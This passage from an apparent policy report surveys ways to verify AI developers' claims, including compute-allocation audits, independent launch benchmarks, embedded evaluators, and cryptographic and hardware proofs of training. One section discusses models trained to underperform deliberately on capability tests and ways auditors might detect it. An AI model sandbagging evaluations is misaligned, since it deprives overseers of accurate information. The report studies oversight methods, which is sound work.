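| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
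| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 66% is the 64% spent directly on capabilities research plus the 2% spent on customer requests whose results the company used for training. Those requests both earned revenue and improved the next model, so the scheme counts them as capabilities work. The unrestricted percentages add up to 100 only if the 19% for customer requests excludes this 2%, so serving customers took 21% in total. The 1% in the last column is the difference between the 20% total and the 19% for direct research.

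The invented example is fairly realistic, judging by Anthropic's share-sale filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. But the filing divides money rather than chip-hours, and research and development includes safety work, so the filing can't show whether the company would meet a cap on capabilities research.

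### What the auditor has to establish

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to establish both that the compute they can see matches the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using any compute they can't see.

Sampling projects can help auditors check the visible compute. If a company had misclassified a tenth of its non-capabilities compute, a random sample of 30 projects would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If it had misclassified only 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Smaller errors are easier to miss but matter less. In the reallocated example, other research takes 11% of all compute, so misclassifying a tenth of it would change the capabilities total by about one percentage point. Sampling helps only if the auditor can examine the projects' code and results,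 not just the company's descriptions.

Sampling the log can't reveal chips that the log leaves out, so the auditor needs a separate count of the company's chips, including rented ones. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such a count, even plans that only require safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody was monitoring.

Dean and Larsen warn that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to evade the audit. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. The 6% figure is an estimate and does not come from a trial.

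The summary of the claim doesn't say what the 6% is a percentage of. The other percentages in the disclosure are shares of total compute, so it most likely means 6 percentage points of that total. A reported 66% would then mean somewhere from 60% to 72%. If it means 6% of the capabilities figure, the range would be 62% to 70%. The difference hardly matters for a company at 66%, but it matters a lot near a 15% cap. On the first reading, an auditor could confirm that a company met the cap only if its reported share was 9% or less. On the second, a reported share of 14% would be low enough.

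### Could an audit confirm a 15% cap?

Suppose Aldine declares computing power equivalent to 1 million H100s. The auditor examines its logs and confirms that capabilities research used exactly 150,000, or 15% of the declared total. An outside analyst also estimates a total of 1 million, but the estimate could be wrong by 20% either way, so the true number could be between 800,000 and 1.2 million.

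If Aldine really has 1.2 million, the auditor has not seen 200,000 of them. In the worst case, Aldine uses all of these for capabilities research:

(150,000 + 200,000) ÷ 1,200,000 = 29%

The true share could be almost twice the cap, even though the auditor classified every visible job correctly. The table shows the same calculation for lower declared shares, and the largest error in the chip count that would still let the auditor confirm that the share is within the cap.

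| Declared capabilities share | Worst case with 200,000 undeclared chips | Largest undercount that still confirms the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29% | 0% |
| 12% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 21% | 11.8% |
| 0% | 17% | 17.6% |

If the true chip count could be 20% above the declared one, the audit can't confirm the cap, whatever share Aldine declares. Even if Aldine declared no capabilities research, undeclared chips could bring its actual share to 17%. To confirm a 15% cap for a company that declares 10%, the auditor would need to know that the true count was no more than 5.9% above the declared one.

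Outside estimates are usually less precise than in this example. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 extends to about 45% above the central estimate. If a company declared the central estimate but had the capacity at the top of the interval, 31% of its capacity would be undeclared.

The outside count can still help catch large violations. If Aldine declared a 66% capabilities share and used all 200,000 undeclared chips for customers, the true share would still be 55%. The count could also show that Aldine's declaration was incomplete. If Aldine declared 700,000 chips and the analyst was confident that it had at least 800,000, the auditor would know to look for the other 100,000.

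An auditor with inside access can narrow the range of estimates using leases, delivery records and invoices. At $2 an hour, renting 200,000 H100s for a year costs about $3.5 billion, which should appear in the accounts of the company or its cloud supplier. The auditor could compare the two sets of accounts, as outsiders already do with the Anthropic contract that SpaceX lists separately. Checks built into the chips might eventually provide a count that relies less on company records.

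### Independent benchmarks at launch

Auditing a benchmark score is simpler than auditing a compute total, because the auditor can run the test instead of reconstructing past compute use. A LessWrong proposal would have independent organisations run launch benchmarks. Each company would submit a checkpoint at least a week before release and tell a tester which benchmarks to run. The tester would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch.

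This would address several causes of disputed scores. A single checkpoint would take every test, so a company could not combine the mathematics score of one version with the conversation score of another. Testing methods would also change less from one model to the next. Anthropic, for example, averaged its SWE-bench Verified results over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 and over 25 for Opus 4.6, and changed the reasoning setting.

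A company could still ask the tester to use the company's own harness, but the tester would also run a standard harness and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra. The tester could update the standard method, provided it marked old and new scores as not comparable.

The submitted checkpoint has to be almost identical to the model that customers get, which the proposal acknowledges is hard to verify. The model signatures in Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 could help. Companies tend to make late changes, so a deadline one week before release might force them to freeze the model earlier or repeat the audited tests after any important change.

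Launch benchmarks would have been less useful for checking o3's FrontierMath score, because OpenAI announced the score four months before releasing the model. The rule would need to cover any score a company announces, including those for unreleased models.

Companies benefit from choosing their own test conditions, so they may have little reason to join. Crash tests give some grounds for optimism. Euro NCAP has published independent safety ratings for new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Some manufacturers initially complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Governments and large businesses could create a similar incentive for AI developers by buying only models that an independent organisation has tested. As a first step, companies could agree on a common method for running public benchmarks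 and publish a joint report.

### Evaluators inside companies

Even a perfect launch test can't show what a company measured but decided not to publish. To find that out, evaluators would need to be present while the company was developing and testing its models. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures such as the company's compute allocation, verify safety practices and report incidents.

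Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would also legally require other frontier companies to host evaluators. The AI Futures Project's August plan similarly describes auditors who would act like privileged employees. It adds that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company used its compute if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though auditors remain the plan's preferred option.

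An evaluator inside Aldine could see all five checkpoint scores before the company chose one. They could also ask why the company repeated a test, and whether it had looked as hard for faults that raised the score as for faults that lowered it.

Evaluators could also test internal models, which matters if regulators use capability scores to decide how fast a company may proceed. Companies would then have a reason to make their models score badly, as they would with limits on loss. The August plan suggests training the models further to reveal hidden ability, and using automated auditors to search the company's research for signs that it had taught them to underperform.

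The value of these arrangements depends on what the evaluators may see and publish. Under a voluntary agreement, a company can narrow the evaluators' work at any time, as Anthropic did when it dropped a planned check of its compute allocation halfway through METR's assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose a written agreement that says what auditors may examine and when the company may restrict them, with independent mediators to resolve disputes quickly. A legal right of access would be stronger than an agreement because the company could not end it if the findings were unfavorable.

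### Confidentiality

Audits expose some of a company's most valuable information. An auditor who sees training logs may learn which methods work and might carry those ideas to other companies they work for. Model parameters are also a target for thieves, and each person given access adds some risk.

Audits of AI companies could protect secrets with methods like those used in corporate acquisitions, where a "clean team" can examine secret documents without taking part in commercial decisions. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers and each see only part of the material. OpenMined's PySyft, software that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their material private, has had trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

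These measures can prevent leaks, but they don't settle how much the public should learn. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. They also recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage companies from using secrecy as an excuse, provided someone independent could judge whether the reason was good.

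Confidentiality is a more convincing objection to publishing research methods than to publishing a compute allocation. If a company disclosed that 66% of its compute goes to capabilities research, competitors would learn roughly what its priorities are, but not how to train a better model. If even that figure were too sensitive to publish, auditors could report it privately to a regulator. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification.

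### Auditor independence

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid offending it. A rule that payment can't depend on the result helps only a little, since the company can hire a different auditor next time. Even unpaid auditors have to consider whether the company will give them access again.

Financial auditors already follow rules against conflicts of interest. Standards in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues think the limit might have to be higher for AI, because there are so few frontier companies to audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors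 and could take away their accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

Strict rules are hard to apply because experts are scarce, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other experts contribute if they disclose their holdings. This compromise seems reasonable for a narrow technical question, such as how to convert hours on one chip into equivalent hours on another, but less so for deciding whether the company misled the public.

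Under the LessWrong proposal, nonprofit testers would ideally run launch benchmarks, with funding from companies, governments and donors. No single funder would be essential, and AI companies would have no seats on the testers' boards. Shared funding would make it harder for one company to punish a bad result, though it wouldn't protect the testers if all the companies disliked the same finding.

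### Cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit possibly several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain, and nobody has yet carried out an audit at the highest levels.

The largest developers could easily afford a $1 million audit. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 averages about $2 million an hour, so the fee equals about half an hour of compute. The same fee could be prohibitive for a small developer. Engineering Group put the cost of training EngGPT2 at €500,000, so even an AAL-1 audit could cost about as much as the training. This supports limiting the more expensive audits to companies near the frontier.

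Evaluators' own budgets are a more serious constraint. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers who evaluate frontier models are struggling with both the speed of AI development and soaring compute costs. Companies could provide the compute, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but a company that supplied it could also limit it. If all the companies paid into a shared fund instead, no single company would have that control.

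### Speed

An audit can be out of date before it is finished. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 within about three months in 2026. Some risks also arise before a model is released, as with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year rather than for every model. A new training run or release would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor things that can change within days. Each finding would state the model version and settings it applied to, and would lapse if either changed significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

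Compute allocation can be checked often because the logs are already digital. A company could automatically classify most new jobs every two weeks, while auditors examined the doubtful cases and compared the chip count with supplier records less often. Judging whether AI has doubled the speed of research will still take longer, because it depends on interviews and disputed benchmarks as well as logs.

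## Technical methods for proving how a model was trained and tested

Auditors who work inside a company see many of its secrets but still depend on logs the company wrote. Researchers are developing methods that could reduce both problems. In most of them, the developer makes a record during training that it can't secretly change later. A verifier then checks parts of the record, ideally without learning how the developer trained the model.

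### Committing to records and re-running a sample

A developer can commit to a file without showing it by publishing its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into one. The developer can later reveal a single file, and the verifier can confirm that it was in the original set, at the claimed position, without seeing the others. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses this method to check a model's answers. The company commits to every intermediate result of the calculation, and the verifier asks to see a few chosen at random.

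*SciCheck* (2026) applies the same idea to training. Training software changes a model's parameters in many small updates, which *SciCheck* groups into segments. For each segment, the developer saves the model at the start, a list of the data used and the parameters at the end. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes one hash that covers all the segments in that pass. A random number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the next hash on a public blockchain, then determines which segments to check. The verifier loads the start of each chosen segment, repeats the updates on the same data and measures how far the result is from the end parameters covered by the hash. The developer can delete the other segments to save storage.

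If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of a run's segments are false and the verifier checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so in a run of 10,000 segments the verifier repeats only 0.6% of the work. If only 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks find one just 45% of the time, and the verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance.

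Sampling can catch a developer that invents or alters part of a run, but not one that leaves work out. Aldine, the hypothetical company, reported 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model whose post-training took another 2.25 × 10²⁵. If Aldine committed only to its pretraining records, every segment would pass. The verifier could detect the omission by comparing the last committed checkpoint with the model that customers use, because their parameters would differ. The comparison wouldn't reveal compute used to generate synthetic data that Aldine then discarded, which counts towards the EU's threshold but doesn't affect the parameters.

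### When honest re-runs don't match

Chips round their results after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Re-running the training on other chips may therefore produce slightly different parameters even if the developer was honest, so the verifier has to tolerate some difference.

If the tolerance is too loose, false segments can pass. In the example with 5% false segments, if each re-run detects a false segment only half the time, 60 checks reveal the fraud 78% of the time instead of 95%. If the developer can keep every false segment within the tolerance, no number of checks will reveal it. If the tolerance is too strict, honest segments can fail. If 1% of them exceed it, 60 checks will produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time, and extra checks make false alarms more likely.

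*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this argument about chains of AI tasks that don't repeat exactly. It also cites work on controlling chips closely enough that repeated calculations match to the last digit, which would remove the need for a tolerance.

### Earlier proofs of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) traces the use of sampled re-runs in AI training to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. Proof-of-learning required the developer to save the model's parameters frequently, which is impractical for large models.

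In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a proof of training data that relies less on saved checkpoints. A language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this improvement on the text that the developer says it used most recently. The test helps confirm that the developer used the declared data, but it is poor at detecting secret additions, because the model predicts the declared text better whether or not other data was added.

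Other researchers tried to prove every step of training mathematically. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and consider such methods too slow for practical use.

### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma's system records every update but repeats only about 1% of them. Its software runs on the developer's machines, alongside the training program, and does four things at each update:

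1. It records fingerprints of the parameters and of the optimiser's state (the running totals that help determine the next change), together with a hash of the declared data.
2. After the training program has made the update, it records the new fingerprints.
3. It calculates a random number from the record so far, which the developer couldn't have predicted. In 1% of cases, this number triggers a "replay challenge": the software repeats the update by the declared method and compares the results.
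4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The finished chain of records is the "witness". Without retraining anything, the verifier checks the signatures, confirms that each update starts where the last one ended, and looks for the finished model's fingerprint in the chain.

The system calculates what Liu and Sharma call a behavioural fingerprint by multiplying each table of parameters by a fixed table of random numbers. The result is much smaller than the original table, and AI chips do this kind of arithmetic very quickly. Some changes to the parameters could cancel out in the multiplication, but they would have to affect many parameters at once, so a random check would be more likely to find them.

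The data hashes cover short, overlapping passages. Anyone with a benchmark question can use them to check whether the same wording was in the training data, without seeing the rest of that data. Developers seldom disclose overlap between benchmarks and training data, so this check would be an improvement, though it would miss questions that the developer had reworded.

### Tests and guarantees

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest, which had 2.02 billion parameters split across two H100s, took at most 1.19 times as long as it did without the system and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same overhead would lengthen a 90-day run by as much as 17 days, a long delay for a company racing its competitors.

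Liu and Sharma also secretly added, removed and swapped training text. With 1% of updates replayed, the system almost always detected changes large enough to affect the model's behaviour meaningfully. They then tried to alter a finished model in ways the fingerprint would miss, and the system detected every alteration they report. An AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a valid record and failed, though they describe this attempt as a minimal exercise and not a full security audit.

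The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser's state, which a replay compares in full, so each such update has about a 1% chance of being detected. A developer would escape detection 99% of the time after one such update and about 5% of the time after 300. For direct edits to the parameters, the proven worst-case guarantee is very weak in a model with billions of parameters, so confidence that the system would catch such edits rests mainly on the experiments.

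The system can certify more when the developer releases more. A verifier with the training data and the parameters can confirm that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. A verifier with only the parameters can still check that particular test questions were not in the training data. A verifier with access only through a paid service can do neither, because they cannot compare the finished model's parameters with the record. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have to let someone examine a closed model's parameters before the system could support a claim about it.

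The record could also help check training compute. It shows how much text the developer used, so a verifier who knew the parameter count could apply the standard formula without relying on the developer's token count. For reinforcement learning, the record would cover the text the model trained on but not the compute used to generate it.

Test results are harder to certify. The system can record the questions a model received and its answers, but Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard doesn't verify the scoring. A developer could prove that its model gave certain answers and still score them too generously.

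All these guarantees depend on the recording software, which runs on machines the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the developer can't alter the software or copy its secret keys. Mathematical proofs could replace that assumption, but they would slow the system down.

### Proofs that reveal only the result

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation gives a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation or trust the developer's computers. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, that every training step followed the declared method, or that training had some narrower property. Proving all of training is by far the hardest because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training takes a long time,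 often involves randomness, carries its state from one step to the next and needs many times more operations than a single answer.

A developer can avoid most of that computation by proving a fact about the finished model instead. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a model's parameters and proves that the model gets a stated result on given text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps.

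Larsen and colleagues discussed a shared test of pretraining loss. For such a test, each company could commit to its parameters before the tester reveals the text, so the company couldn't have trained on it. The tester would never see the parameters. But the company could still commit to a deliberately weakened checkpoint.

Some test results depend on an outside source, such as human judgement, a laboratory experiment or a web page. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that, in a standard theoretical model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge method works for all calculations that consult an outside source. They also show that this limit does not apply if the source digitally signs each answer. If human markers signed every mark, a company could prove that its model scored 82 out of 100 while keeping the answers secret. The signatures would show who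 gave the marks, though not whether the marks were fair.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Secure hardware is a more direct way to show which model was tested. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia calls its version confidential computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an inspector could check that the model a company serves to customers is the one that was tested. During a test, the chip hashes the model's parameters and the code that runs it, then signs the hash with a private key stored in the chip. The machines that serve customers do the same. If the hashes match, the inspector knows that both ran the same model. The company doesn't see the test questions, and the tester doesn't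 see the parameters.

Matching hashes is a very strict test, because a harmless late correction to one parameter changes the hash as completely as swapping the whole model would. Scher and Thiergart suggest a signed history of every change, which would let an inspector see that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The hash also covers only what goes into it, so if the harness is left out, identical hashes could accompany very different scores, like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

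The hardware has improved since Scher and Thiergart wrote. In November 2024, Nvidia's confidential computing worked on only one H100 at a time, too few for a leading model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support confidential computing across several chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the technology on H100 and Blackwell chips usable at a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive.

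Nvidia did not design this protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a company has physical access to its own chips. However, Scher and Thiergart were considering hostile governments with billions of dollars to spend on cheating. A company that wants a few more points on a benchmark has much less reason to break into its own hardware, so imperfect protection could still help check published scores.

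### Chips that count their own operations

Petrie and colleagues propose adding a second, simpler processor to AI chips. This "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all the data going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys. The processors could combine their records across thousands of chips into one signed statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. A company could then show the EU's AI Office that it trained its model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP without disclosing the exact total.

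A chip's count of operations can differ from the company's figure even when neither has been falsified. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on the chips. A rule would have to specify which number to use. Otherwise the same run could be exactly at a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or 50% above it, and a dishonest company could pass off other work as repeated calculations.

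Every method that starts from the developer's own records can miss work the developer hides. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes all the data entering or leaving a computing cluster, while the company keeps the information needed to repeat the work. The verifier later selects some of the hashes and has the work behind them repeated. If the results keep matching, and the declared work would have kept the cluster busy, the company had no spare capacity for anything else. Each hash can cover a short or a long period. One hash a month would need almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computing.

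This approach can put a low upper limit on hidden training. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the verifier can account for 95% of that time. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 360,000 GPU-hours would deliver about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold. The limit applies only to the cluster with the device, so the verifier would still need a count of the company's other chips.

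### Using a rival to check a claim

A verifier with full access to two models may still be unable to afford a thorough comparison. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how such a verifier could use two powerful parties with opposing interests, only one of which is honest. Its example is comparing two models that predict how proteins interact, where finding each correct answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment.

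In the simplest version, the verifier sends both parties the same random questions. The parties report what each model answered and, where necessary, the correct answer. If their reports agree, the verifier accepts them, because one of the parties is honest. If they disagree, the verifier checks one disputed item to find out which party lied, then relies on the other for everything else. A verifier working alone would need to run roughly 10,000 experiments to estimate the difference between the models to within one percentage point. With the two parties, it needs to run at most one itself, although the parties still have to run their own.

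Canetti and colleagues also cover the case where both models are very accurate. If every question is equally likely and each answer is either right or wrong, the verifier can, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any ε above zero. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong once in a million questions, the chosen model is wrong at most 1.1 times in a million. However, the amount of computation the two parties must do can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

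AI companies could be suitable parties because each gains from exposing a rival's false claim. But they would have to let each other query their models, and their interests are not always opposed. If Aldine and its rival Brill both wanted to stay outside a limit on loss, both might understate their models' ability, and the verifier would have no disagreement to investigate.

### How close the methods are to use

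Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use. A "high" feasibility rating means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Method | Feasibility in November 2024 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of training runs | High | Less than 1 year |
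| Re-running parts of a training run | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust to do the re-runs | Medium | 1 to 6 years |
| Showing that the tested and deployed models match | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures | Medium | 2 to 5 years |
| Accounting for all of a data centre's chip-hours | Medium | Less than 1 year |
| Proving that a test brought out a model's full ability | Medium | 1 to 5 years |

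Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of these estimates. They also assumed worldwide political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such effort has begun, so what has happened since 2024 is weak evidence of whether the estimates were right. They add that it may be impossible to prove that a test brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI.

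Partial re-running has advanced from proposals to working software, but only on a small scale. Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many parameters as Liu and Sharma's largest model, and Meta trained it on up to 16,384 chips at once, while Liu and Sharma used two. They found that the overhead grew fairly predictably with model size, but nobody has shown that this holds for a model as large as the leading ones.

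The field is also new. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a meeting of about 40 people as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader event in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In a LessWrong discussion, *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant suggests verifying the answers of finished models first, and relying on audits after training until methods for verifying the training itself are ready.

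Scher and Thiergart also emphasise that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for immature technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code needs no new chips or proofs to tell whether a cluster is training a model, but the company then has to trust the inspector with its secrets. They rate staff interviews and whistleblower protections as highly feasible within a year.
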